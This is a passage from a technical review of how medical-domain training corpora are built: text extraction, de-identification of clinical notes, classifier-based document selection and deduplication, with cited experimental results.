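In medical text, individual errors may matter more than the average error rate. If a program misses a decimal point and turns 1.5 mg into 15 mg, the result is still a well-formed number, and none of the four Polish detectors would flag it. Training on that text then makes the model more likely to produce the wrong dose.

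### Journal articles in XML

PubMed Central distributes many of its papers as XML, in which tags mark every title, paragraph, table and reference, so reading order is not a problem. The typical fault comes from deleting tags without regard to what they mean, and a model trained on the text then learns wrong numbers. If the program drops superscript tags, a platelet count of 150 × 10⁹ per litre becomes 150 × 109, and a hazard ratio of 0.8 followed by a superscript citation to reference 3 becomes 0.83.

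Many developers delete the reference list. Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment supports this, but deleting it is a disadvantage if the model is supposed to cite papers.

Splitting long papers into chunks can separate an abbreviation from its definition. Authors usually define an abbreviation once, near the beginning, so a later chunk may contain only "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. The model then has to infer the meaning from the surrounding words. Expanding abbreviations with a fixed dictionary avoids this, but it inserts the wrong term, such as a wrong diagnosis, whenever the dictionary's meaning differs from the paper's.

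### Web pages

A web page surrounds its article with menus, cookie notices, copyright lines and links to other articles. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most web corpora, offers ready-made text files that keep much of this material. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared these files with the output of two rule-based extractors, resiliparse and trafilatura, on 900,000 pages. The ready-made files were at least twice as long on average, so much of a model's training on them goes to predicting menus and similar text.

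Removing this boilerplate helps, at least in small models. *Cleaner Pretraining Corpus Curation with Neural Web Scraping* (2024) trained models of 160 million parameters on Common Crawl pages. The models averaged 31.2 on eight general tests when a basic parser extracted the text, 37.1 with trafilatura, and 38.1 with a neural extractor. On ClueWeb22, another web collection, the averages were 39.6, 40.8 and 41.1. Stripping boilerplate therefore added about one to six points, and the neural extractor added at most one more.

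The result is similar for a larger corpus. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, built an extractor around a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. The program cuts a page into blocks, and the model only labels each one "main" or "other", so it cannot invent text. Running the model on every page would take too much compute, so the team grouped pages built from the same template, used the model to label one page per group (0.4% of all pages) and turned the labels into rules for the rest.

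They then applied identical filtering and deduplication to this text and to text from trafilatura. Models trained on the first corpus averaged 50.82% on 13 tests, compared with 49.74% for models trained on the trafilatura corpus. *Dripper* (2025) reports the same gain of 1.08 points and the same scores for the comparison corpora, so the two papers describe the same experiment.

A gain of that size is hard to distinguish from chance. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) trained a billion-parameter model three times on text from each of two extractors. The average scores on a set of general tests were 28.3 and 28.6, with standard deviations between runs of 0.7 and 1.0. The choice of extractor did determine which pages passed a quality filter. Only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one of three extractors. Combining all three gave 71% more tokens with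 no loss on the general tests, and removing near-duplicates reduced the gain to 58%. For a narrow medical field with few good pages, the extra text may matter more than a point on a benchmark.

### Tables and code

The choice of extractor affects structured text much more than general tests show. Li and colleagues compared how jusText, Trafilatura and Resiliparse handle tables. They found that jusText usually deletes them. Trafilatura converts them into a text format with column markers but sometimes loses the contents of cells. Resiliparse keeps the contents, separated by spaces, but sometimes merges columns. In a dosing guideline, a deleted table would leave "adjust the dose as shown below" with nothing after it, and merged columns could pair a dose with the wrong level of kidney function.

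To measure the effect, Li and colleagues collected web pages containing real data tables, extracted them in each of the three ways, and trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mix of 20% table pages and 80% general text. The models then answered questions about Wikipedia tables. In a similar experiment with pages containing program code, the test was to write short programs.

| Extractor for the added pages | Table questions | Code, added at the end of training | Code, trained from scratch |
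|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 11.9 | 25.0 | 18.1 |
| trafilatura | 3.7 | 24.0 | 18.6 |
| jusText | 1.6 | 21.4 | 16.1 |
| no added pages | 1.1 | 22.5 | 18.9 |

The model without table pages scored 1.1 even though it trained on twice as many tokens. The differences were smaller for code, and adding the pages helped only in the last stretch of training a model that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. JusText tends to leave code out, and trafilatura often strips the indentation. In both settings, adding pages extracted with jusText gave worse results than adding none.

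The team also mixed the resiliparse table pages into the final part of training of an existing 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on table questions rose from 5.0 to 22.4, compared with 29.3 for Llama 3 8B, while its general score barely changed. Medical papers report many of their results in tables, and exams like MedQA would probably not show whether an extractor had lost them.

### Formulas

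Mathematics is the best test of how a single extraction fault affects a model. Web pages encode formulas in several ways, including MathML, a markup language for equations, and LaTeX, a typesetting language that a script in the page converts to symbols. Trafilatura deletes MathML elements, so a worked solution can read "substituting into gives, so", and a model trained on it learns the wording of mathematical arguments without the formulas.

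Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaMath*, converted MathML, special characters, and subscript and superscript tags into LaTeX before extracting text from the pages. They then continued the pre-training of TinyLlama, a model with about a billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens from one 2024 crawl. The model averaged 11.2 on five mathematics tests before this training, 22.0 after training on ordinary trafilatura text, and 23.8 after training on trafilatura text from the converted pages. Resiliparse on the converted pages gave 22.5, apparently because it let more page noise through. Most of the improvement came from training on mathematical pages at all, and preserving the formulas contributed about a seventh of it. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) includes parts of the MegaMath corpus in its pre-training mix.

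Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025) report larger gains in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, but they changed several things at once. They re-extracted the pages listed in earlier mathematics corpora, including OpenWebMath, FineMath and MegaMath, using Lynx, a text-only browser that keeps the layout of equations and code. A 14-billion-parameter language model then removed boilerplate and put all formulas into LaTeX, and a classifier selected the best pages. To compare corpora, they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens, 30% of them from the mathematics corpus being tested.

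On MATH, a set of competition problems, the new corpus gave a score of 40.6, against 35.8 for FineMath, 34.0 for MegaMath's refined subset and 29.2 for OpenWebMath. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, its lead over FineMath was only 0.3 points. The MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a standard error of about 2.2 points. By Wang's rule, a gap must exceed about 4.3 points to be convincing, so the 4.8-point lead over FineMath is just large enough. With 300 billion tokens and larger versions of the corpora, the lead grew to 9.6 points.

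This experiment does not isolate the effect of extraction, because the new corpus also had a different selection of pages and corrections made by a language model. It was much larger too, so the shorter run's 30 billion mathematics tokens amount to about three passes over FineMath's 9.6 billion tokens but less than one over the new corpus's 52 billion.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested fidelity more directly by having GPT-5.1 rate 100 pages that appeared in all four corpora, on a scale from 0 to 3. For preserving formulas, their corpus scored 2.55, FineMath 2.31, OpenWebMath 2.28 and MegaMath 1.85. GPT-5.1 treated the Lynx text as the original, which probably favours their corpus because it was built from Lynx text. Even so, their corpus scored lower than FineMath on faithfulness to the content (2.44 against 2.63), because the cleaning model sometimes compressed or reworded passages.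 That may be worthwhile in mathematics, but it is riskier in a drug monograph, where a reworded contraindication can change the advice.

### De-identifying hospital notes

De-identification removes or replaces the names, dates, addresses and record numbers in hospital notes. This protects patients but also changes the training text. A recognition model, usually an encoder, first marks the personal details. The software then deletes the whole sentence containing a detail, replaces the detail with a placeholder, or substitutes an invented detail of the same kind (pseudonymisation). Invented names also help hide any real names the model missed, because a reader cannot easily tell which are real.

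About 6% of MIMIC-III, the most widely used collection of English hospital notes, consists of placeholders in double asterisks and square brackets. In *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification*, Landes, Chaise and colleagues (2025) continued the pre-training of RoBERTa, a general encoder, on the notes with placeholders and, separately, on a copy with invented details in their place. To fill the gap after "Delivering OB: Dr.", the first model produced an asterisk and the second produced "Jones".

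On a test of finding personal details in medical records, placeholders did slightly better with the large version of RoBERTa (an F1 of 98.4 against 98.2), while invented details did slightly better with the multilingual version (97.99 against 97.69). The substitution method may have limited the benefit of invented details. The program drew dates at random from 2010 to 2022, so a patient's discharge could come years before admission, and the large RoBERTa trained on invented details more often mistook medical terms such as "TSH" (thyroid-stimulating hormone) for hospital names. In *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings*, Alsentzer, Murphy and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier encoder pre-trained on de-identified notes. It improved results on three clinical tasks but did less well on two de-identification tasks, which they attribute to the difference between de-identified notes and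 test notes with synthetic names.

Neither study could compare its models with one trained on the real names. Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, using 17.9 gigabytes of Swedish notes from the Karolinska University Hospital. Their recogniser found 84 million personal details. They trained one model on the original text, one on the text with every sentence containing a detail removed (about 19% less text), and one on the text with the details replaced by invented ones. All three models started from the same general Swedish encoder and trained for three passes over their corpus. The scores are F1.

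| Task | General model | Original notes | Sentences removed | Details replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.832 |
| Finding personal details | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| Finding clinical terms | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.854 | 0.861 |
| Certainty of diagnoses, per text | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.731 | 0.736 |
| Certainty of diagnoses, per word | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.672 | 0.684 |
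| Detecting adverse drug events | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.191 |

Training on any kind of clinical text raised the scores, and de-identifying the text barely lowered them, even though the recogniser was rather inaccurate. It missed 45% of full dates, and about 15% of the words it marked as locations were something else, so it also damaged some ordinary text. The clearest loss came from removing sentences, on the task of finding personal details, where the model had been trained on few examples of such details.

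Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) tested the difference more thoroughly in a follow-up, *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*. They fine-tuned the model pre-trained on original notes and the model pre-trained on notes with replaced details 300 times in all, on ten splits of five datasets, with and without replaced details in the fine-tuning data. Pre-training on original notes never did significantly better. The model pre-trained on notes with replaced details was significantly better at assigning diagnosis codes (0.835 against 0.821) and finding clinical terms (0.861 against 0.851). This is weak evidence that replacement improves a model, because each model was pre-trained only once and chance differences between runs could explain the result.

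All four studies used encoders. A decoder trained on MIMIC-III's placeholders could reproduce them in a discharge summary. Decoders also pose a greater privacy risk. Researchers have extracted whole passages of training text from GPT-2, while similar attempts on BERT models have largely failed.

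## Finding domain documents in a general web crawl

Most pages in a general web collection have nothing to do with medicine, so a developer looking for medical pages must sort through hundreds of millions of documents. Searching for medical words takes little compute, but it also returns pages from vitamin shops and crime reports. A large language model judges pages much better but takes too much compute to run on every page. Developers therefore usually use label-and-distil, in which the large model labels a sample of pages and a smaller model trained on those labels classifies the rest.

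### Label-and-distil with a German corpus

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, used this method to build FineMed-de, a German medical corpus. They started from the 427.7 million documents (234.8 billion words) in the German part of FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of Common Crawl pages.

They took about 260,000 of these documents and prompted Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, with a yes-or-no question about each one. They limited each answer to one token, so labelling a document took little more compute than processing its text. The answer was "yes" for 49,000 documents and "no" for 215,000.

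Three people checked the labels by reading 100 of the documents, half marked "yes" and half "no". By their judgement, Mixtral's precision (the share of its "yes" answers that were right) was 92%, and its recall (the share of the medical documents it found) was 90%. All three rejected a page that linked to a mango chicken curry recipe and praised tiger nuts. Two rejected an article on personality tests and a directory entry for an orthopaedic surgeon in Cologne.

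Next, Doll and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder with 279 million parameters, on nine-tenths of the labelled documents and kept the rest as a test set. The encoder gives the probability that a document belongs in the medical group. They preferred losing a good page to keeping a bad one, so they kept only documents with a probability of at least 0.9. On the test set, this gave a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.8.

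The encoder took about 400 GPU hours to process the whole German collection, at roughly 300 documents per second on each GPU. It kept 7.3 million documents (1.7% of the collection) containing 5.1 billion words (2.2%).

The test-set figures measure agreement with Mixtral, so they count its mistakes as correct. The human check also overstates Mixtral's recall, because the checkers read equal numbers of "yes" and "no" documents, although "no" was more than four times as common. The checkers judged about five of the 50 "no" documents to be medical. If a tenth of all 215,000 "no" documents were medical, Mixtral missed about 21,000 medical documents and found 45,000, a recall of 68%. This estimate is very rough because it rests on five documents.

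### Topic and quality in one question

The prompt instructed Mixtral to judge whether a document was "both medical and high quality". Documents had to be scientific, accurate and well structured, and news stories and similar writing by non-experts were excluded. An accurate newspaper article about heart attacks should therefore get the same label as a non-medical page. The small classifier learns this combined judgement, so it can't score topic and quality separately. A developer who wanted the same topic with a looser quality standard would have to relabel the sample.

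Other teams judge topic and quality separately. In *Aqulia-Med LLM*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 label the subject of each of 20,000 Chinese and English documents twice, dropped those whose labels disagreed, and trained a multilingual BERT on the remaining 17,000. The classifier reached an F1 of 84% on medical text, and a different model then scored quality. Huang and colleagues filtered French web pages with an existing 26-topic classifier, which kept 5.3% of them, and then scored quality.

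The definition of the topic also matters. *DETER* (2026) had a language model label 50,000 educational web pages by subject, ignoring vocabulary. The labels reached an F1 of 0.89 against 300 that the developers assigned by hand. The paper's definition of medicine comes from Rathi and Radford, who wanted to remove medical knowledge from a model, and it leaves out psychiatry, epidemiology, and pregnancy and childcare. Someone building a medical model would want those subjects, since doctors and licensing exams deal with all of them.

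With definitions this different, the gap between 5.3% of French pages and 1.7% of German ones probably says little about the two languages.

### Thresholds and base rates

The precision of 0.95 was measured on a test set in which about 19% of documents (4,900 of 26,400) were medical. One document in twenty in FineMed-de would be a mistake only if medical documents were equally common in the German collection.

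The test figures give the classifier's false-positive rate, which is the share of non-medical documents that it wrongly keeps. With a recall of 0.8, it found about 3,920 of the 4,900 medical documents. With a precision of 0.95, it also kept about 206 of the 21,500 others, or 0.96%. Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020), in *Language ID in the Wild*, give the formula for the precision to expect on a crawl:

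$$\text{precision} = \frac{x\,r}{x\,r + (1-x)\,f}$$

Here $x$ is the share of documents that belong to the wanted group, $r$ is the recall and $f$ is the false-positive rate. Suppose 2% of a million documents are medical. The classifier finds 16,000 of these 20,000. It also keeps 0.96% of the other 980,000, or about 9,400. Precision is then 16,000 out of 25,400, or 63%.

| Share of documents that are medical | Precision at the same recall and false-positive rate |
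|---|---|
| 19% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 81% |
| 2% | 63% |
| 1% | 46% |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the classifier makes mistakes as often on ordinary web pages as on the test set. There is evidence that it makes fewer. When Doll and colleagues ran it on a random sample of the German collection, it marked only 0.89% of documents as medical. A false-positive rate of 0.96% would be enough to account for all of them.

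The test set probably contained harder documents than the web at large. If the labelled sample had been typical of the German collection, the classifier would have kept about 16% of the collection, not 1.7%. The sample was probably enriched with health-related pages, although Doll and colleagues describe it only as a sample of the collection. The 1.7% and the 0.89% are also inconsistent, since a random sample of this size should match the whole closely. The actual precision of FineMed-de could be well above 63% or below it. People could measure it directly by reading a few hundred of the documents that the classifier kept, but the human check covered Mixtral's labels instead.

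Some of the mistakes would also do little harm. Because of the combined prompt, Mixtral may have labelled some sensible health articles in the test set "non-medical" for being too informal.

A classifier can score well on held-out text and still perform badly on a web crawl. Caswell and colleagues built classifiers to find text in hundreds of languages on the web, and one covering 224 languages had a median F1 of 96.8% on held-out text. But for many of the less common languages, people who read the crawled text judged only about 5% of it to be in the right language. Half of the supposed Oromo corpus was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are very common in Oromo. Medical topic filters make milder errors. When Huang and colleagues had a language model check a sample of their filtered French pages, it rejected about 27.5%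 for having too little medical content.

A developer can raise the threshold further to increase precision. If 2% of documents are medical and recall stays at 0.8, reaching 95% precision would require cutting the false-positive rate from 0.96% to 0.09%. In practice, raising the threshold would also lower recall.

A second check is often the better choice. The first classifier cuts 427.7 million documents to 7.3 million, so a large model would have to read only one document in 59. Medical documents are also far more common in what remains, so the same false-positive rate would leave a much smaller share of non-medical documents in the final set than it would on the full crawl.

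### What the selected text added

To test FineMed-de, Doll and colleagues continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general instruction-tuned model. One copy trained on FineMed-de for two passes, about 22 billion tokens. Another trained with the same settings and number of tokens on German pages drawn at random from FineWeb2, so the raw corpus had already gone through FineWeb2's general cleaning. The tests were three medical parts of MMLU in German and 500 machine-translated MedQA questions.

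| Model | Anatomy | Clinical Knowledge | College Medicine | MedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 50.2 | 59.1 |
| Random German text | 56.3 | 75.5 | 61.8 | 53.2 | 61.7 |
| FineMed-de | 62.2 | 76.6 | 68.2 | 52.6 | 64.9 |
| Random German text, merged | 55.6 | 73.6 | 68.2 | 54.4 | 62.9 |
| FineMed-de, merged | 65.2 | 75.8 | 65.9 | 54.2 | 65.3 |

FineMed-de raised the average by 5.8 points. Random German text raised it by 2.6, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on choosing medical documents. The remaining 3.2 points are the measured benefit of selection. The standard error of each average is about 1.6 points, so by Wang's rule a gap must be at least about 3.2 points to be convincing, and this one barely meets that threshold.

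The average also gives each test equal weight, although Anatomy has 135 questions and MedQA 500. Across all 1,073 questions, the FineMed-de model answered 668 correctly and the random-text model 649, a lead of 1.8 points. The whole lead comes from Anatomy (8 more correct answers) and College Medicine (11 more), because the FineMed-de model was three questions ahead on Clinical Knowledge and three behind on MedQA. A three-question difference out of 500 is too small to show that random text is better for MedQA, but selection brought no visible benefit on that test, which has the most detailed patient cases. Doll and colleagues caution that College Medicine is known to contain many questions with wrong answer keys.

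The last two rows show the models after merging, which blends the parameters of the newly trained model with those of the original. Doll and colleagues merged them because continued pre-training had damaged the models' ability to follow instructions. Merging narrowed the gap between the two corpora to 2.3 points, which is within sampling error. The model trained on random text now scored higher on College Medicine by four questions and on MedQA by one.

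The comparison separates the effect of choosing documents from that of training longer on German, but it can't separate topic from quality because the prompt combined them. FineMed-de excludes both well-written general pages and poor pages about diabetes, while the random text includes both. Testing which part of the selection helped would take at least two more models, one trained on medical pages of any quality and one on good pages about other subjects. Each corpus also had only one training run.

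Doll and colleagues trained two other models on FineMed-de without a random-text control. Mistral-7B rose from 49.7 to 56.3, and to 56.5 after merging. Mistral-Small-24B rose from 71.9 to 73.5, and to 74.9 after merging. Given the Qwen result, general German text might have produced a good part of these gains.

The side effects varied by model. On German tests outside medicine, Qwen's average score rose from 60.5 to 62.6, but the 24-billion-parameter model's fell from 70.8 to 68.4, mostly because its GSM8K score dropped from 65.0 to 53.8. The team also had GPT-4.1-mini compare answers to translated medical questions. It picked the merged Qwen model's answers over the original's 66% of the time, and Qwen's share of wins against the original 24-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 31%. The merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original. The merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207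 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before training.

### Searching in rounds: DeepSeekMath

A developer who already has a good collection of domain text can use it as the positive examples and skip the labelling. But a classifier trained on one collection mostly finds more pages like those in it. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by repeating the search and widening the set of examples each time, and many later teams adapted this design.

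Shao and colleagues took their starting examples, or seed, from *OpenWebMath* (2023), whose developers had accepted some off-topic pages to avoid losing mathematical ones, the opposite of the preference behind FineMed-de. They trained a fastText classifier on 500,000 of its pages and 500,000 random web pages, then ran it on the 40 billion Common Crawl pages left after removing duplicates. At that scale, a false-positive rate of 1% would let in about 400 million wrong pages. They therefore ranked the collected pages by score and kept only the top, choosing the cut-off by training models on the best 40, 80, 120 and 160 billion tokens. In the first round they kept 40 billion tokens.

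To find pages the classifier had missed, the team grouped Common Crawl by website and treated a site as mathematical if the first round had collected more than 10% of its pages. They then manually marked which web addresses on these sites led to mathematics, such as the question pages of MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians. They added the missed pages at those addresses to the seed data and trained a new classifier on the larger set. They stopped after the fourth round, with 35.5 million pages and 120 billion tokens, because the third round had already collected nearly 98% of the data.

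The 98% figure shows that the search had stopped finding much new material, but it may still have missed some of the mathematics on the web. A classifier repeatedly trained on sites it already rates highly can reach this point while consistently missing some relevant pages.

The team compared the result with other corpora by continuing to pre-train a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on each one for 150 billion tokens.

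| Training corpus | Size in billion tokens | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| MathPile | 8.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenWebMath | 13.6 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Proof-Pile-2 | 51.9 | 14.3 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeekMath corpus | 120.2 | 23.8 | 13.6 |

The model trained on the pages found by the search scored twice as high on GSM8K as the model trained on OpenWebMath, the collection the search started from. Part of this gain comes from having more distinct text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, which took about eleven passes over OpenWebMath but little more than one over the DeepSeekMath corpus. Shao and colleagues also compared models after 50 billion tokens, about one pass over Proof-Pile-2, and the model trained on their corpus was already ahead, which suggests that its pages were also better on average. More than 85% of MathPile is research papers, and training on it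 did not improve the small model's scores on these tests, which is a warning against selecting text by prestige.

### Later searches

The slow part of the DeepSeekMath method is having people mark web addresses. *MAmmoTH2* (2024), which covers science and engineering as well as mathematics, replaced this step with an automatic rule. Its first classifier collected 100 billion tokens. *MAmmoTH2* then kept only websites with more than 1,000 collected documents, drew new positive examples from those sites, and retrained the classifier, which collected 40 billion tokens. The rule favours large sites, so in medicine it could drop a small patient organisation that has the best pages on one disease.

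Other teams used a language model to label training documents, which brought the search close to label-and-distil. *MathCoder2* (2024) trained its first classifier on seed pages, as before, and its second on 3 million documents that Mixtral had labelled as mathematical or not. *MedXIAOHE* built its medical quality filter in much the same way.

When Zhou and colleagues built MegaMath, they also found that their first classifier, developed on a single snapshot of Common Crawl, was less accurate on snapshots from other years. For the second version they drew pages from all the snapshots, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and added worked solutions to the positive examples. In small training runs of 5 billion tokens, pages chosen by the second classifier gave better models, and the worked solutions made the most difference.

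Their evaluation also shows why a classifier should be tested on text unlike its training pages. The classifier easily exceeded an F1 of 90% on 20,000 held-out pages of the same kind as the training pages, but averaged only 81.8% on research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia and question-and-answer sites. Changes to the training and text standardisation raised that average to 98.8%. A medical classifier trained on web pages needs the same test on guidelines, case reports and drug leaflets, which look quite different from health websites.

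*OProver* (2026) describes a newer version for formal mathematics, meaning proofs that a computer can check. A fastText classifier searches a pre-training corpus, the highest-scoring documents join the seed set, and the cycle repeats. No person or language model checks these documents, so wrongly selected ones can join the seed set too. The developers therefore add a final filter. A small model converts each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents getting similar lists, and the filter drops any document too far from its nearest seed example. The classifier can then accept more documents, because the filter can remove irrelevant ones.

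Some developers don't use repeated rounds. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) trained a mathematics classifier once, on 500,000 positive and 500,000 negative pages, while noting that repeated training had worked better elsewhere. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tried a classifier search but abandoned it because mathematics makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, and precision fell sharply whenever they tuned the classifier to find more of it, as the base-rate formula predicts. They instead compiled a list of 229.5 million pages from four existing mathematics corpora. Combining corpora built with different classifiers reduces the effect of any one classifier's blind spots, but it can only recover pages that at least one earlier team had found.

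## Removing duplicated text

A corpus built from several sources usually contains some text more than once. A single paper can appear as a PubMed abstract, a PubMed Central article and a page on the publisher's website. Training on these copies wastes computing time even where, as in the biography experiments, it does not change how many other facts a model can store.

Simple fingerprints miss most of this repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a large web corpus whose developers had already removed identical paragraphs. They built one tool to find exact repeats inside documents and another to find documents that are nearly the same.

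### Exact repeats and the suffix array

Checking every passage against every other passage would take far too long. Lee and colleagues instead sort the text so that repeats end up next to each other. They join all documents into one long sequence and list every position in it, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows. This list is called a suffix array. For the word "banana" it looks like this:

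| Start position | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|
| 6 | a |
| 4 | ana |
| 2 | anana |
| 1 | banana |
| 5 | na |
| 3 | nana |

The entries for positions 4 and 2 are neighbours in the list and both begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in the word. The program only has to go down the list once, comparing each entry with the next. When two neighbours begin with the same 50 or more tokens, it treats the shared passage as a duplicate and can delete it from one of the documents.

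Matches under 10 tokens are common in any text. Lee and colleagues found no false matches when they read a sample of 25-token matches, and they doubled that length to set a cautious minimum of 50 tokens. Building the list for C4 (350 gigabytes of text) took under 12 hours on one machine with 96 processor cores, and deduplication took less than an hour more.

### Near-duplicates and MinHash

Two documents can be almost identical without sharing a long exact passage, for instance when a website repeats a paragraph with a different city name each time. MinHash finds such pairs by comparing the sets of short word sequences in the documents.

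The Jaccard index of two texts is the number of word sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences across both. For example, the hospital note lines "patient resting comfortably in bed no acute distress" and "patient sitting comfortably in bed no acute distress" each contain six three-word sequences. They share four and have eight different sequences between them, so their Jaccard index is 4/8 = 0.5.

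Computing the Jaccard index for every pair of documents would again take too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function turns each sequence into a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Each of the eight sequences is equally likely to have the smallest number. If one of the four shared sequences has it, both documents keep the same number, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard index. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of numbers.

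Lee and colleagues used sequences of five words and 9,000 hash functions, and divided the numbers into 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. For a pair with Jaccard index $s$, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

| Jaccard index | Chance of becoming a possible match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
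| 0.8 | 99.5% |

The program then checks each possible match by counting the words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. It keeps the pair as a match if the edit similarity based on this count is above 0.8.

The two lines about the patient in bed differ in one word out of eight, which gives an edit similarity of 0.875. They would pass the second check but almost never reach it, because their Jaccard index is too low. Changing one word alters a large share of the sequences in a short text, and hospital notes are often short.

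### What deduplication did for general models

Lee and colleagues used MinHash to mark near-duplicates, which made up 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news pages. They used a suffix array to find repeated passages, which contained 7% of C4's tokens and 19% of RealNews's. They then trained decoders with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on each deduplicated version.

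In "Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better", removing duplicates had its clearest effect on memorisation. The paper measured the share of tokens that belonged to a 50-token passage copied from the training data, using 100,000 texts that each model wrote without a prompt. After one pass over the corpus, the share was 1.93% for the model trained on the original C4, 0.19% for the model trained on C4 without near-duplicates, and 0.14% for the model trained on C4 without exact repeats.

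The effect on prediction was smaller. The models had similar perplexity on C4 text that occurred only once. On Wikipedia, the model trained without exact repeats had a perplexity almost 3 points lower than the model trained on the original, while repeated runs of a smaller model differed by about 1 point. On test passages that also occurred in the original training data, the deduplicated models did worse, as expected. (Removing benchmark questions from a training corpus uses similar tools for a different purpose.)

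Removing near-duplicates also saved a little energy. It used 41.5 kilowatt-hours but shortened training enough to save about 230 kilowatt-hours, roughly 4% of the total.

Later work supports deduplication more as a way to reduce memorisation than as a way to improve prediction. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes small models trained on 100 million tokens from either C4 or a more thoroughly deduplicated version. The models trained on the deduplicated text had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text, and 59 passes over the data worked best for both datasets. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the report on a large open model, recommends deduplication even where it improves neither loss nor task scores, because it reduces leakage of training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that Lee and colleagues' deduplicated models memorised less, but notes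 that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some duplicates.

### Why hospital notes are the hard case

Duplication is far more common in hospital records than on the web. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes written in one US health system from 2015 to 2020. A word counted as duplicated if it belonged to a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 notes to 54.2% in 2020 notes. The method finds only exact copies, so the real figure is probably higher.

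Much of this duplication comes from copy-forward, in which a clinician copies an earlier note into a new one and updates what has changed. Hospitals expect many notes to be both complete and updated daily, so copying is the obvious way to write them. In Steinkamp and colleagues' data, 54% of the duplicated text came from the same author's notes and the rest from someone else's.

Templates also produce duplicated text. The record system inserts headings, lists of symptoms the patient does not have, or a standard normal examination, and the clinician edits them. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) used system logs to trace the text of outpatient notes at a medical centre in Oregon. In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the text, copying supplied 14.7%, and clinicians typed 29.4%. Copying accounts for a larger share on hospital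 wards. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports that 46% of the text in 23,630 inpatient notes was copied, 36% came from templates, and 18% was written by the note's author.

Notes also contain phrases written for legal and billing reasons, such as a senior doctor's statement that they examined the patient in person. These phrases appear in almost the same words in thousands of patients' notes and contain no clinical information.

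Copy-forward does more harm than uniform repetition because some patients have far more notes than others. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) showed the effect of uneven repetition on older text-mining methods. Doubling every document in a set of newspaper articles did not change the list of word pairs that a text-mining program found, but repeating some sentences up to five times and others only once filled the list with false pairs. In real notes from kidney patients, one note copied five times and signed by "John Doe NP" (a nurse practitioner) was enough to make "Doe NP" look like a medical term. Similarly, a patient with hundreds of copied notes can easily contribute more text to a language model's training data than dozens of patients with one note each.

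### The Landi experiments

In *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (2023), Landi, Alleva and colleagues studied how much of this repetition a clinical model needs. They combined 2.1 million notes from MIMIC-III with 2.1 million intensive-care notes from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. They used Lee and colleagues' suffix-array program, with the minimum match length set to 100 instead of 50, to find passages that occurred in more than one note, then split the matches into sentences.

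They then had to separate legal and administrative phrases from repeated clinical information. With the help of two physicians, they labelled several thousand repeated sentences and fine-tuned GatorTron, a clinical encoder with 345 million parameters, to recognise the irrelevant ones. On held-out sentences its precision was 0.97 and its recall 0.80. This gave them four versions of the corpus:

| Version | Tokens | Reduction |
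|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 1.90 billion | – |
| Without repeats inside a note | 1.89 billion | 0.5% |
| Also without irrelevant repeats between notes | 1.87 billion | 1.6% |
| Without any repeats | 1.12 billion | 41% |

Legal and administrative phrases accounted for only about 1% of the tokens, so nearly all the saving comes from deleting repeated clinical text.

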